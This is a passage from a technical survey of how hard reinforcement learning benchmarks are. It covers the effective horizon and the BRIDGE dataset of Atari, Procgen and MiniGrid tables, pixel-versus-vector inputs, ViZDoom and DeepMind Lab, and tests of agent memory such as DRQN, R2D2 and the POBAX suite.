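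where the brackets mean rounding up. With 3 actions and 10 steps, there are 59,049 sequences. Half of them, rounded up, is 29,525, and at 10 steps each the agent needs 295,250 steps. With all 18 Atari actions and the same 10 steps, it needs about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$. At the usual fifteen decisions a second, the first search takes five and a half hours and the second about 38,000 years, although ten decisions cover only two-thirds of a second of play.

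Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that, for any algorithm, some deterministic problem takes at least $T(\lceil A^T/2 \rceil - 1)$ steps, only one episode fewer than exhaustive search needs. The lock is such a problem because each failed attempt rules out one sequence and gives no information about the others.

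Real games take far fewer steps to solve than the worst case. For the first 50 decisions of Freeway, with 3 actions, the worst case is about $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ steps, but PPO found the best possible play in 329,000 steps and DQN in 40,000. Laidlaw and colleagues needed to know the actual structure of games like Freeway, as well as their length and number of actions, to explain the difference.

### Counting the states

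The BRIDGE dataset contains complete tables of states, actions, transitions and rewards for 155 deterministic MDPs. Of these, 67 come from Atari games, 55 from Procgen, a collection of 16 games with automatically generated levels, and 33 from MiniGrid, which consists of simple mazes and rooms on a grid. The program that built the tables started from a game's opening position, tried every action, saved each new position and continued from there. It then merged positions with the same screen, rewards and successors.

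The number of states grows quickly with the length of play. Pong has 255 states within its first 20 decisions, 16,000 within 40, 2.9 million within 70 and 34.6 million within 100. A saved position of the Atari simulator takes up to 12 kilobytes, so 100 million of them could fill more than a terabyte without compression. The largest jobs used up to 500 gigabytes of memory, and building and analysing one table could take around five days.

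Laidlaw and colleagues therefore cut the episodes to between 10 and 200 steps and dropped any version with more than 100 million states. To fit more play into each episode, they held each Atari action for 30 frames, or half a second, instead of the usual four. They also ended the episode at the first lost life and used the minimal action sets.

### GORP and the effective horizon

The tables make it possible to calculate exactly how much each action is worth to a player who acts at random afterwards. In many of the MDPs, the action worth the most to this random player was also the best action for a perfect player. In Freeway, for example, a chicken that is one lane further across is more likely to reach the other side even if it then moves at random.

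This led them to a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP):

1. At the first decision, it tries each action in $m$ episodes, and plays randomly for the rest of each episode.
2. It averages the returns for each action and permanently adopts the action with the highest average.
3. At the next decision, it replays the actions it has adopted, tries each candidate in the same way, and adopts the best one. It repeats this until the last step.

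GORP can also look further ahead by trying every sequence of $k$ actions, following each with random play, and adopting only the first action of the best sequence. Like the Brute, it learns a fixed list of actions and depends on the game being deterministic.

The algorithm makes $T$ decisions, tests $A^k$ sequences at each, and plays $m$ episodes of $T$ steps per sequence, so it uses $T^2 A^k m$ steps in all. If we write $m$ as a power of $A$, this becomes $T^2 A^H$, where

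$$H = \min_k \big( k + \log_A m_k \big)$$

and $m_k$ is the smallest number of episodes that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. Laidlaw and colleagues call $H$ the effective horizon. Suppose a game has 3 actions and 10 steps, and GORP succeeds with $k = 1$ and $m = 9$. Then $H = 1 + \log_3 9 = 3$, and GORP needs $100 \times 27 = 2{,}700$ steps instead of the worst case of 295,250.

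In the combination lock, the correct first action has the highest value under random play, but only because one random continuation in $A^{T-1}$ succeeds. GORP would need an enormous number of episodes to detect this difference, so $H$ is about as large as $T$. If every correct action instead earns a point, a few episodes are enough and $H$ stays small even in a long game. $H$ also stays small if the game awards all those points at the end, because GORP's random episodes run to the end and collect them. An older measure, the effective planning window, counts only the rewards within a fixed number of steps, so by that measure this last game would be as hard as the lock.

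The table compares six of the Atari versions in BRIDGE. The fourth column shows the number of steps estimated from the effective horizon, and the last two show how many PPO and DQN needed to find the best possible play, with a limit of five million steps.

| Game and decisions | States | Worst case | Effective-horizon estimate | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, 10 | 5,460 | $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ | 3,600 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
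| Private Eye, 10 | 12,900 | $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ | 14 million | 42,000 | 25,000 |
| Freeway, 50 | 34,000 | $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 18 million | 329,000 | 40,000 |
| Pong, 30 | 2,010 | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 4.7 billion | 141,000 | 97,000 |
| Breakout, 30 | 2,800 | $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ | 60 billion | not solved | not solved |
| Montezuma's Revenge, 15 | 8,470 | $5.1 \times 10^{19}$ | 4.2 trillion | not solved | not solved |

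Montezuma's Revenge has fewer states here than Private Eye or Freeway, so its difficulty can't come from a large number of states. An explorer that methodically tried all 18 actions in every state would need at most 2.3 million steps, less than half of what PPO and DQN received. The search is enormous only for an agent that explores at random. Exploration bonuses try to exploit this difference between methodical and random exploration.

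The results for Private Eye and Breakout don't match the usual labels. Private Eye is listed as a hard-exploration game, but both agents easily solved its first five seconds. Both failed on 15 seconds of Breakout, where even random play scores. "Solved" here means finding the highest possible score in the time allowed, and an agent can score steadily at Breakout without reaching that maximum.

### How well the effective horizon predicts success

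Laidlaw and colleagues ran PPO for five million steps on each of the 155 MDPs and compared the results with whether it was optimal to choose the action with the highest value under random play.

| Best action under random play is optimal | PPO solved | PPO did not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

The property held in 104 of the 155 MDPs, and in 80 of the 95 that PPO solved. Predicting PPO's success from this property alone would be right in 116 cases, or 75%, whereas always predicting success would be right in 61%. The 24 cases where the property held but PPO failed include the 15-step Montezuma's Revenge, where the values under random play identify the right actions but are too close together for a random explorer to rank.

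The overall figure is two-thirds, but the share varied widely between benchmarks. By the values that Laidlaw and colleagues list for each MDP, the property held in all 33 MiniGrid environments and 42 of the 55 Procgen levels, but in only 29 of the 67 Atari versions. Some of the other Atari versions needed only a little lookahead, but in the 100-step version of Breakout, GORP would have to test every sequence of 74 actions. The finding that good play often follows from random play is therefore weaker for Atari than for the whole dataset.

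They compared the effective horizon with four earlier ways of estimating how many steps an agent needs. The table gives the results for PPO. The correlation measures how well each estimate ranks the MDPs that PPO solved, from easy to hard. The error is the factor by which a typical estimate was too high or too low.

| Basis of the estimate | Correlation | Typical error | Solved or not, predicted correctly |
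|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every action sequence (worst case) | 0.24 | 72 billion times | 63% |
| Visiting every state and action by random play | 0.35 | 6.3 million times | 72% |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 110,000 times | 75% |
| Visiting every state and action methodically | 0.26 | 20 times | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 times | 86% |

The numbers of steps that DQN and PPO needed had a correlation of 0.77, so the effective horizon predicted PPO's performance about as well as DQN's performance did. The percentages in the last column somewhat overstate every estimate's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-off between "solved" and "not solved" that worked best on these same results. On this measure, the effective horizon's lead nearly disappeared for DQN, where it was right in 86% of cases and the planning window and the random-visit estimate were each right in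 85%.

The effective horizon also only moderately predicted the effect of reward shaping. Shaping adds small rewards for progress, such as approaching a goal or opening a door. Laidlaw and colleagues built 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid environments. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. When the planning window was the predictor, the correlation was 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN.

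The effective horizon clearly fails on Pong. It implied that 15 seconds of the game would take about five billion steps, but GORP took about 80 million, and PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 150,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that PPO and DQN learn to hit the ball once and reuse that skill in every rally, whereas GORP has to find the right action separately at each step. The effective horizon doesn't account for this kind of generalisation, which neural networks are supposed to provide.

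Nobody can calculate the effective horizon of a full-length Atari game, because that requires the complete table. Laidlaw and colleagues instead ran GORP on deterministic, single-life versions of the seven games from the first DQN paper, with the usual four-frame skip and up to 30 minutes of play. GORP beat both PPO and DQN on two games and at least one of the two algorithms on three more. Tuning its number of episodes separately for each game gave it an advantage, but it is still surprising that such a simple method could compete.

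### Adding randomness

GORP is unlikely to succeed in a game with sticky actions, because a memorised list of actions soon leads to unexpected states. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm for such games, SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning). Like GORP, SQIRL plays randomly after each decision it tests, but it trains a neural network to predict the return from any state and action instead of averaging returns from one exact position. It can then apply a few rounds of the Q-learning update to look further ahead, and choose the action with the highest predicted value.

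They redefined the effective horizon so that it no longer depends on GORP:

$$\bar H = \min_k \big( k + \log_A (1/\Delta_k^2) \big)$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the smallest difference in any state between the best action and the next best, after $k-1$ rounds of looking ahead from the random player's values. It resembles the suboptimality gap but uses these shallow estimates instead of the values of perfect play. With returns scaled between 0 and 1, 3 actions and a gap of 1/9 give $\bar H = 1 + \log_3 81 = 5$ for $k = 1$. Halving the gap quadruples the number of samples.

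The researchers added sticky actions to all 155 BRIDGE environments. In more than half of them, always taking the action that would be best if all later actions were random still earned at least 95% of the highest possible return. Within five million steps, PPO solved 96 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. Its training times had a correlation of 0.83 with PPO's, compared with 0.48 between PPO and DQN.

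This is good evidence that random exploration with a little lookahead is enough for many of these problems. It is weaker evidence that PPO and DQN succeed for the same reason, since they could solve the same problems in other ways. Laidlaw and colleagues also acknowledge that SQIRL needs far more tuning than PPO or DQN. They searched for the best lookahead and number of episodes separately in every environment. On six full-length Atari games, SQIRL beat both PPO and DQN on three and lost to both on two.

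### The same game from pixels or from numbers

All these measures describe the underlying MDP and don't account for the input the agent receives. Conserva and Rauber found some evidence that this may not matter much. In their Colosseum experiments, the regret of four neural-network agents, including DQN, was related to the diameter or to the variability of values, as it was for tabular agents. But the input was a short vector that identified each state, such as the agent's coordinates on a grid, so the agents never had to extract anything from an image.

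In 2025 Conserva and colleagues tested this with a new library, Pharos, that can present the same MDP to an agent as an image or as a vector of numbers. Its four types of environment are an open grid, a frozen lake with holes to avoid, and simplified versions of Freeway and Breakout that can have millions of states. When researchers change the grid size, the number of cars or the paddle width, the software recalculates the diameter and other measures.

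DQN was trained on many variants of each environment, with either a vector or an image as input, using five seeds, for 50,000 steps in the small environments and 600,000 in the large ones. On a four-by-four frozen lake without randomness, it reached an average return of 0.98 from the vector and 0.00 from the image. In Breakout, on a board 12 squares high and 10 wide, it averaged 49.8 from the image and 34.4 from the vector, and the image was better in all ten variants without randomness.

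The rules, rewards, diameter and gaps were identical within each pair, so no measure of the MDP alone could have predicted the differences. Conserva and colleagues suggest that neural networks handle long lists of separate facts poorly. A grid world's vector holds only a few coordinates, while Breakout's must describe many objects. They add that no current tool can confirm this.

They also fitted linear models to predict DQN's regret from the diameter, the suboptimality gaps and the effective horizon, and reported the share of variation that each model explained ($R^2$).

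| Model | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| All environments and both inputs together | 0.09 |
| Image input only | 0.3 |
| Vector input only | 0.6 |
| Frozen lake only | 0.96 |
| Breakout only | 0.92 |
| Freeway only | 0.67 |
| Open grid only | 0.42 |

The measures worked much better for vectors than for images, consistent with the earlier Colosseum results. On Freeway, the only significant predictor was whether the agent received an image or a vector. Each environment's fit has its own coefficients, so the fits, though they look impressive individually, don't give a common scale for comparing Freeway with Breakout.

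Conserva and colleagues argue that their findings don't depend on DQN, because PPO's performance correlated with DQN's at 0.81. Their Freeway results make this less certain. Across 30 combinations of game settings and randomness, DQN scored higher with images than with vectors in 26, while PPO scored higher with vectors in 23. The better input depended on the learning algorithm, so a measure that accounted for both the game and its input would still not be enough to rank difficulty for every agent.

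The differences in results reflect both the input and the network, because DQN used convolutional layers for images and fully connected layers for vectors. Training was short by Atari standards, and the simplified games are much easier to see than the originals. Even so, the frozen lake result is hard to dismiss, since a table-based agent learns that problem easily and DQN with images did not learn it at all.

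### What the short copies leave out

Full tables exist for only a small part of Atari, and the selection isn't random. BRIDGE covers 39 of the 57 games, and Breakout, Freeway, Pong and Atlantis supply 28 of its 67 Atari versions. Laidlaw and colleagues had to leave out games that branched too quickly, and they removed any version in which every sequence of actions earned the same reward. The second rule excludes games whose first reward lies beyond the time limit, and exploration matters most in those games. BRIDGE omits Gravitar, Pitfall!, Solaris and Venture, four of the seven games on the 2016 list of hard-exploration games.

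Of the 67 versions that remain, 41 last ten seconds or less, whereas researchers often allow 30 minutes for a full game. The version of Private Eye covers five seconds, and the version of Montezuma's Revenge covers six. That is just enough time to earn a reward but not to explore the maze or learn to save keys for later doors. An effective horizon calculated for such a short version applies to the opening of the game and may be very different for the rest.

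Shortening a game can also make its opening harder. In the six-second Montezuma's Revenge, the reward comes only at the end of the 15 decisions, so a random player has no time to wait or turn back after a mistake. The estimate of 4.2 trillion steps corresponds to about a billion random episodes for each action that GORP tests. Burda and colleagues reported that a random agent playing the ordinary game, with a decision every four frames, finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is so large that the time limit and the longer frame skip probably account for much of it.

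## What first-person games measure about hidden information and memory

Theorists' measures of difficulty describe the full state of a game, but a first-person player sees only part of it. A Breakout screen shows the whole playing field, and the only important thing missing is motion, which four stacked images supply. A Doom screen shows only what is in front of the player, up to the nearest wall. It doesn't show an enemy two steps behind the player or the medical kit in the room the player has just left. Corridors at opposite ends of a map can look identical, so a player may not know where they are.

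A first-person agent may need to remember things for much longer than an agent playing Breakout. An Atari frame stack covers less than a quarter of a second. In Doom, a player might notice a medical kit, fight for 20 seconds and then go back for it. At Doom's 35 frames a second, 700 frames have passed since the kit was last in view.

The camera angle alone doesn't determine whether a game tests memory. Some Atari games hide important information, such as the doors in other rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, and some first-person tasks show everything the agent needs on a single screen.

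### ViZDoom

In ViZDoom, the agent sees the screen image and can also receive a few numbers, such as its health and ammunition. It acts by pressing combinations of keys. Researchers can build their own scenarios by choosing the map, the rewards, the permitted actions and the conditions that end an episode.

Kempka and colleagues tried a DQN-style agent on two scenarios. In the simpler one, the agent stands at one side of a rectangular room and a motionless monster appears somewhere along the opposite wall. The agent can step left, step right or shoot. It earns 101 points for killing the monster and loses 5 for each missed shot and 1 for each action. The agent received only the latest frame, which was enough because the monster is always in view. The best agent skipped four frames between decisions and averaged 82 points. An agent that skipped none averaged 52, and one that skipped 40 averaged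 56.

The other scenario takes place in a maze with an acid floor that steadily drains the agent's health. The agent survives by collecting medical kits and avoiding vials of poison, and it scores a point for every frame it stays alive, up to 2,100. Kits appear at random places during the episode, so remembering where they were helps the agent. The agent's input was its health, the time and the last four images. It made a decision every 11 frames, so the images covered about one second.

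After a million training steps, the agent averaged about 1,300 points, compared with 284 for standing still. It often hesitated, turning left and right on the spot, and Kempka and colleagues thought this was the most probable cause of its mediocre score. The agent's short memory could explain the hesitation, since a medkit drops out of its input about a second after the agent turns away, but they did not test a longer memory.

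### The Doom competitions

Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski (2018), in *ViZDoom Competitions*, describe two contests, in 2016 and 2017, in which programs fought each other in Doom. Entrants could train their programs however they liked, but during matches the programs received only what a human player would see on the screen. The score was frags, meaning kills minus suicides. One track used a map that entrants knew in advance, and the other used maps they had never seen.

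| Contest | Winner | Frags | Runner-up | Frags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, known map | F1 | 559 | Arnold | 413 |
| 2016, unseen maps | IntelAct | 256 | Arnold | 164 |
| 2017, known map | Marvin | 248 | Arnold2 | 245 |
| 2017, unseen maps | Arnold4 | 275 | YanShi | 273 |

Frag counts from different years aren't comparable, because they depend on the opponents and because the 2017 rules made dead players wait ten seconds before returning. F1, which won on the known map in 2016, came fifth in 2017 with 164 frags. The margins in 2017 were also too small to establish which agents were better. The organisers doubted that a lead of 413 to 393 in the 2016 contest would hold if the contest were repeated.

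A high ranking did not always reflect what a program had learned. In 2016, Arnold crouched all the time because its developers had written a rule by hand that made it do so. No other program could aim up or down, so most shots went over its head. On the unseen maps, Arnold died 5 times and the winner died 83 times. The organisers disabled crouching the next year.

The programs in the contests showed little memory. Wydmuch and colleagues observed that they often passed each other without giving chase, apparently forgetting opponents who had left the screen. Some programs were capable of remembering, such as Arnold, whose aiming module was a recurrent network, but the maps probably made memory less useful. In 2017 the maps were small enough for opponents to meet often, so a program that lost sight of one enemy soon found another. On the known map used in 2016, moving at random and aiming well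 was already fairly effective.

In the 2016 contest no program came close to human competence. In the 2017 contest one of the organisers could still beat every program by a considerable margin, though it took effort and focus. That was an informal comparison with a single player, and it applies only to the programs of that time. Within a year, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) reported human-level play at capture the flag, a team game, in a version of Quake III Arena. Its agents received only pixels and played on automatically generated maps, so the 2017 defeats did not mark a limit on what agents could learn from a first-person view.

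### DeepMind Lab

DeepMind Lab, which is built on Quake III Arena, places more emphasis on navigation. The agent receives the reward and an image from the player's viewpoint, and researchers can add depth or the agent's speed. The agent can move, jump, crouch and look in any direction. Beattie and colleagues supplied three kinds of maze, which differ in what changes between episodes and therefore in what the agent has to remember.

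| Maze | What changes each episode | What the agent must work out during the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed maze, fixed goal | Starting position | Where it is |
| Fixed maze, random goal | Starting position and goal | Where it is and where the goal is |
| New maze | Everything | The layout, the goal and its own position |

In the first two kinds, the agent can learn the layout over thousands of episodes and store it in the network's weights, as an Atari agent can with the map of Montezuma's Revenge. The weights can't hold the position of a goal that moves every episode. In the random-goal maze, the best strategy is to find the goal once and then return to it as quickly as possible from anywhere. This requires memory in the narrower sense, because the agent must retain something it saw a minute ago and won't need after the episode ends. In a new maze, it must also remember the corridors.

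These richer worlds take more computation to simulate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* (Beeching et al., 2019) lists more than 3,000 frames a second for ViZDoom on one processor core and more than 200 for DeepMind Lab. At those speeds, ten billion frames would take one core about 39 days with ViZDoom and 19 months with DeepMind Lab. A graphics card narrows the difference, since Beattie and colleagues measured nearly 1,000 frames a second for DeepMind Lab with one.

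In 2018, DeepMind released DMLab-30, a suite of 30 DeepMind Lab levels that share the same controls and kind of input. *Scalable agent architecture for distributed training* (Soyer, Purves and Espeholt, 2018) describes tasks that include following language commands, using keys to open doors and foraging for mushrooms. Google DeepMind's *Releases* also lists levels from Psychlab, a simulated psychology laboratory. In one, the agent has to learn which response goes with which picture, and the pairings change every episode.

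A single agent can train on all 30 levels at once, whereas the usual Atari protocol trains a separate agent for each game. Soyer and colleagues introduced IMPALA to do this. Many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner, which updates the network. The copies play with slightly outdated policies, and a correction called V-trace compensates for the delay. IMPALA scored about twice as high as the older A3C and needed a tenth of the data. It also did better when trained on all the levels together than on each separately.

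Researchers usually summarise DMLab-30 by capping each level's human-normalised score at 100% and averaging over the levels. This average combines navigation, memory, language and aiming, so an agent can raise it without remembering better, for example by tagging opponents more accurately. To support a claim about memory, researchers need scores from the separate levels, or a comparison that changes only the agent's memory.

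### How agents carry the past

The history of what an agent has seen and done grows with every step, so agents compress it into a memory $m_t$ of limited size, mostly in one of three ways.

With a frame stack, the memory is the last few observations, for example $m_t = (o_{t-3}, o_{t-2}, o_{t-1}, o_t)$. A longer window makes the input larger, and the network has to process every image in it again at each step.

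A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers of fixed length and rewrites it at each step:

$$m_t = \mu(o_t, a_{t-1}, m_{t-1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the latest observation, $a_{t-1}$ the previous action and $\mu$ a function that the network learns. The network can in principle remember a fact, such as the position of a goal, for an entire episode, but it has to learn which facts are worth keeping from short training sequences. If each sequence covers ten steps, no sequence includes both the sight of a goal and the moment 300 steps later when its position is useful. The LSTM, the most common recurrent network in these experiments, has gates that control how much of the old memory survives each step, which helps it retain information for longer.

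A transformer keeps an encoding of each step in a window of the past and calculates how much weight to give each encoding when making a new decision. A fact from 100 steps earlier can influence the decision directly, without having to be preserved through 100 memory updates. The window is limited, but Transformer-XL extends it by reusing stored results from earlier segments of play. In the experiments in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), these stored results cover 128 steps.

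Developers can also program an agent's memory by hand. YanShi, the runner-up on the unseen maps in the 2017 Doom contest, used a standard robotics method that estimates the player's position while mapping the surroundings. It did not have to learn how to remember places, but it could store only the kinds of information its developers had planned for.

### Flickering Atari

One of the first tests of recurrent memory in deep reinforcement learning used Atari games with part of the input removed. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) replaced one layer of DQN with an LSTM of the same size. The resulting Deep Recurrent Q-Network (DRQN) received one image per step instead of a stack.

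"Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs" argues that four stacked images already reveal the state in all 49 games of the 2015 DQN study. This is roughly true of games like Pong, but not of Montezuma's Revenge, which shows only one room at a time. The paper makes games partially observable by blanking the entire screen with a probability of one half at each step. A player of this flickering Pong has to infer the ball's path from the remaining screens.

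Estimating the ball's direction takes at least two visible images. A stack of four has fewer than two visible images 31% of the time, while a stack of ten does only 1% of the time. Hausknecht and Stone therefore compared DRQN with a DQN that received ten images, and trained DRQN on sequences of ten steps. Both networks had access to the same stretch of the past and differed mainly in how they processed it.

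In flickering Pong, where scores range from -21 to 21, DRQN averaged 12.1 points and DQN averaged -9.9. Individual units in DRQN's recurrent layer responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle or the agent missing it. No single image shows movement, so the network had evidently learned to combine images over time.

Pong was an exception. Hausknecht and Stone found no systematic advantage for the recurrent network across ten flickering games. They also compared the two agents on nine games without flicker. The table lists the games where the difference was statistically significant in at least one version.

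| Game | DRQN, ordinary | DQN, ordinary | DRQN, flickering | DQN, flickering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | | | 12.1 | -9.9 |
| Frostbite | 2,875 | 519 | 414 | 436 |
| Beam Rider | 3,269 | 6,923 | 618 | 1,686 |

In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving ice floes to collect material for an igloo. DRQN scored more than five times as much as DQN on the ordinary game, where it learned to get past the first level reliably. That lead vanished when half the screens were hidden, though it should have persisted or grown if better memory had caused it. The recurrent layer probably helped the agent learn Frostbite in some way unrelated to recovering hidden information.

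Hausknecht and Stone also took the best agents from the nine ordinary games and tested them with flicker, the missing screens that these agents had not trained on. Both networks lost much of their score, but DRQN kept a larger share of it at every rate of flicker. However, a training update took about 77 milliseconds for DRQN, compared with 27 for the DQN with ten images.

DRQN's memory received images but not the agent's actions. Actions matter when the screen goes blank, because a player who has just pushed the paddle left can estimate its position without seeing it. In *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017) combined each image with an encoding of the action before passing both to the LSTM. They reported better learning in several partially observable problems, including flickering Atari games. Tao and colleagues also give their memory agents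 the previous action.

### R2D2 on Atari and DeepMind Lab

Combining a recurrent network with experience replay creates a problem that DQN doesn't have. Screens in the replay memory stay valid, but the recurrent state computed with them becomes outdated as the network changes. Hausknecht and Stone avoided this by setting the recurrent state to zero at the start of each training sequence. The network then trains as though every sequence began a new game, which makes it harder to learn to remember anything for longer than the sequence.

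Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this staleness in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* and designed an agent to address it, Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN (R2D2). Many copies of the game run in parallel and send sequences of 80 steps to a shared replay memory, each with the recurrent memory the agent had at the time. Before training on a sequence, the current network processes its opening steps without learning from them. This "burn-in" brings the stored memory close to what the current network would remember.

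R2D2 used one network design and one set of hyperparameters for every Atari game. Its median human-normalised score over 57 games was about 1,920%, more than four times the previous best, and it scored above the human reference on 52 of them. On DMLab-30 it matched the best earlier result.

The Atari gain was much larger than the gain on DeepMind Lab, although Atari games hide far less information from the agent. When Kapturowski and colleagues removed the recurrent network and kept the rest of the agent, the Atari median fell to about 590%. Most Atari games can be played well from a few stacked images, so the recurrent network must have done more than fill in missing information. It may have made the screens easier to interpret or the values easier to learn. The same may be true of the 35.6% improvement that Clark and colleagues obtained in 2025 by adding a recurrent network to an Atari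 agent. Both results are good evidence that recurrent networks help on Atari, but weak evidence that memory is the reason.

### Memory improvability

Tao and colleagues proposed a test for whether an environment can measure improvements in memory. They call an environment memory improvable if agents that receive more information about the state clearly outscore agents that receive less, with other factors roughly equal. The gap is how much a good memory could raise the scores of the agents with less information. If there is no gap, a higher score must come from something other than better memory.

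The board game Battleship illustrates the idea. Ships are hidden on a grid, and the player fires at one square at a time until every ship has sunk. Tao and colleagues distinguish three versions by what the agent receives:

1. **The last shot only.** The agent learns whether its latest shot hit. To use any earlier result it has to remember it.
2. **All past shots.** The agent receives a grid that marks every hit and miss so far. This is equivalent to a perfect memory, since nothing in the past could add to it.
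3. **The full board.** The agent also sees the ships.

An agent with an excellent memory could turn the first version into the second but not the third, because memory can't reveal a ship that nobody has hit, so the second version is the fair target. The suite's game has 14 ship squares on a board of 100. Each shot loses one point, and sinking the whole fleet earns 100. An agent that saw the ships would need only 14 shots and score about 86. Random firing without repeats would take about 94 shots on average and score about 6. A player with a perfect memory would score somewhere in between, and the remaining gap to 86 comes from luck and missing information, which better memory can't overcome.

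The kind of hidden information also matters. Tao and colleagues point out that single-frame Atari and many of the robot tasks used to test memory hide only speeds, which an agent can recover from a few recent steps. Success on these tasks is not evidence that an agent could find its way back through a maze. Tao and colleagues also left out pure tests of recall, such as repeating a shuffled deck of 52 cards in reverse, because these measure little besides how long a memory lasts.

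### When less information scores higher

More information about the state can't lower the best possible score, since an agent can ignore it, but in practice an agent with more information can still score lower. Tao and colleagues tested this with simulated robots that learn to walk or run. The full state lists the positions and velocities of the robot's parts, and in the masked versions the agent receives only the positions or only the velocities.

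In most of these tasks, including the position-only versions of Ant (a four-legged robot) and Walker (a two-legged one), recurrent agents with the masked input outscored memoryless agents with the full state. The results cover 30 seeds, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The recurrent network must have helped learning enough to outweigh the missing half of the state.

Researchers often compare recurrent and memoryless agents on a masked task, but memory may not explain all of a recurrent agent's lead. If the recurrent agent also beats a memoryless agent that has nothing hidden from it, part of its lead has another cause.

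Training settings can have similar effects. Tao and colleagues rebuilt the layouts of DeepMind Lab's three fixed mazes as small, flat grids. The agent sees the six squares in front of it, and both its starting position and the goal change in every episode. On the smallest maze, agents trained with 256 copies of the game running in parallel generally did better than agents trained with 64, although both groups had 10 million steps of experience in total and the same amount of the maze was hidden from them. With 128 steps from each copy per round of training, 256 copies allow about 305 rounds and 64 copies about 1,220, so the agents with more copies learned from fewer but larger batches.

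On the version of Walker that reveals only velocities, widening the network's layers from 32 to 64 and then 256 units also improved scores, though the second increase helped less. Two papers that used different layer widths could therefore disagree about which memory design is better, even if they ran the same game.

Poorly chosen settings can also hide a real benefit of memory. Results from an earlier benchmark, POPGym, suggested that memory did not help agents play Battleship, but Tao and colleagues found that it did. They attribute such conflicts to differences in tuning, because many earlier studies used their learning algorithm's default settings.

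### What the POBAX suite found

Tao and colleagues built their own suite, POBAX, from tasks that passed their test. On each task, they compare an ordinary memoryless agent with a better-informed one.

| Task | What the ordinary agent receives | What the better-informed agent receives | Better-informed agent's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze | The side of the reward, at the first square only | The side of the reward at every step | Memoryless |
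| RockSample, two sizes | A reading for the rock it has just tested | The latest reading for every rock | Recurrent |
| Battleship | Its last shot and whether it hit | All past shots | None: a programmed strategy |
| Walker and HalfCheetah | Velocities | Positions and velocities | Recurrent |
| DeepMind Lab-style mazes, two layouts | The six squares in front | The whole map, centred on the agent | Memoryless |
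| Ant and HalfCheetah from images | One image, 32 by 32 pixels | A short list of numbers describing the body | Memoryless |
| Crafter without inventory | An image with the player's possessions removed | The surroundings and possessions | Transformer |

The T-Maze is the simplest of these tests. The agent learns at the start whether the reward will be up or down, walks along a corridor and chooses at the end. The right choice earns 4 points and the wrong one costs 0.1. Before discounting, an agent that has forgotten the hint can only guess and averages 1.95 points, while one that remembers it always gets 4.

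The experiments tested three PPO-based agents with memory. One used a recurrent network. Another added a training signal called the λ-discrepancy, which compares two estimates of the same value that should agree if the agent's memory captures everything relevant. The third used Transformer-XL. General settings such as network width were fixed within each task, while others such as the learning rate were tuned separately for each algorithm. After tuning, the experiments were run with 30 seeds.

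All three agents scored above the ordinary memoryless agent and below the better-informed one. Tao and colleagues conclude that the gains most probably came from coping with hidden information. The T-Maze and maze results support this best, because the ordinary and better-informed agents there used the same type of network and the same kind of input, and differed only in how much information they received.

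In other tasks, the gap between the ordinary and better-informed agents has other causes too. In RockSample and the two velocity-only tasks, the ordinary agent is memoryless but the better-informed one is recurrent, because a recurrent network scored higher even with the full state. Part of the gap therefore comes from the difference in networks. In the image-based robot tasks, the ordinary agent must interpret images while the better-informed one receives a list of numbers. Some of that gap would remain even with perfect memory, since the Pharos experiments showed that changing from pixels to numbers can alter a score when nothing is hidden.

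POBAX also tests agents on simplified versions of DeepMind Lab's mazes. In 2025, agents learned the smallest maze with 256 copies of the game and 10 million steps, and the next with 512 copies and 100 million steps. Tao and colleagues left out the third and largest as an unsolved challenge for all three agents. These flat mazes have only three actions and no 3D images, so difficulties with vision or aiming can't explain the failure. But the reward arrives only at the goal, and the agent has to find the goal before there is anything to remember. Tao and colleagues attribute the failure to hard exploration as well as the difficulty of keeping track of position. Like success in a deathmatch, failure in the third maze is therefore unclear evidence about an agent's memory.

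### How to test for memory

These results suggest a practical test that works for any game in which researchers can control what the agent receives:

1. Train an agent on the game's ordinary observations.
2. Train the same agent, with the same network size, number of game copies and amount of experience, on observations that contain more of the state. Tune both equally well.
3. Compare the scores. A clear gap means that hidden information is costing the agent points. If there is no gap, the game in its present form is a poor test of memory.
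4. Add the memory to be tested and see how much of the gap it closes.
5. Train the agent with memory on the fuller observations too, to find out how much the new network helps when little or nothing is hidden.

The last step guards against the problem with the masked robots. Suppose an experiment gave these scores, which are invented for illustration:

| Network | Ordinary observations | Fuller observations |
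|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 20 | 35 |
| Recurrent | 50 | 60 |

The recurrent network gains 30 points on the ordinary observations and 25 when the missing information is supplied. If the benefit of memory simply adds to the network's other advantages, only about 5 of the 30 points come from remembering. A paper that reported only the left-hand column could not show this.

If the fuller observations include things the agent could never have learned by playing, as the full Battleship board does, even perfect memory will not close the gap. If they come in a different format, the comparison also measures how easily the network processes each format. A small gap is also ambiguous, because the agent may have failed to use the extra information for reasons unrelated to memory.

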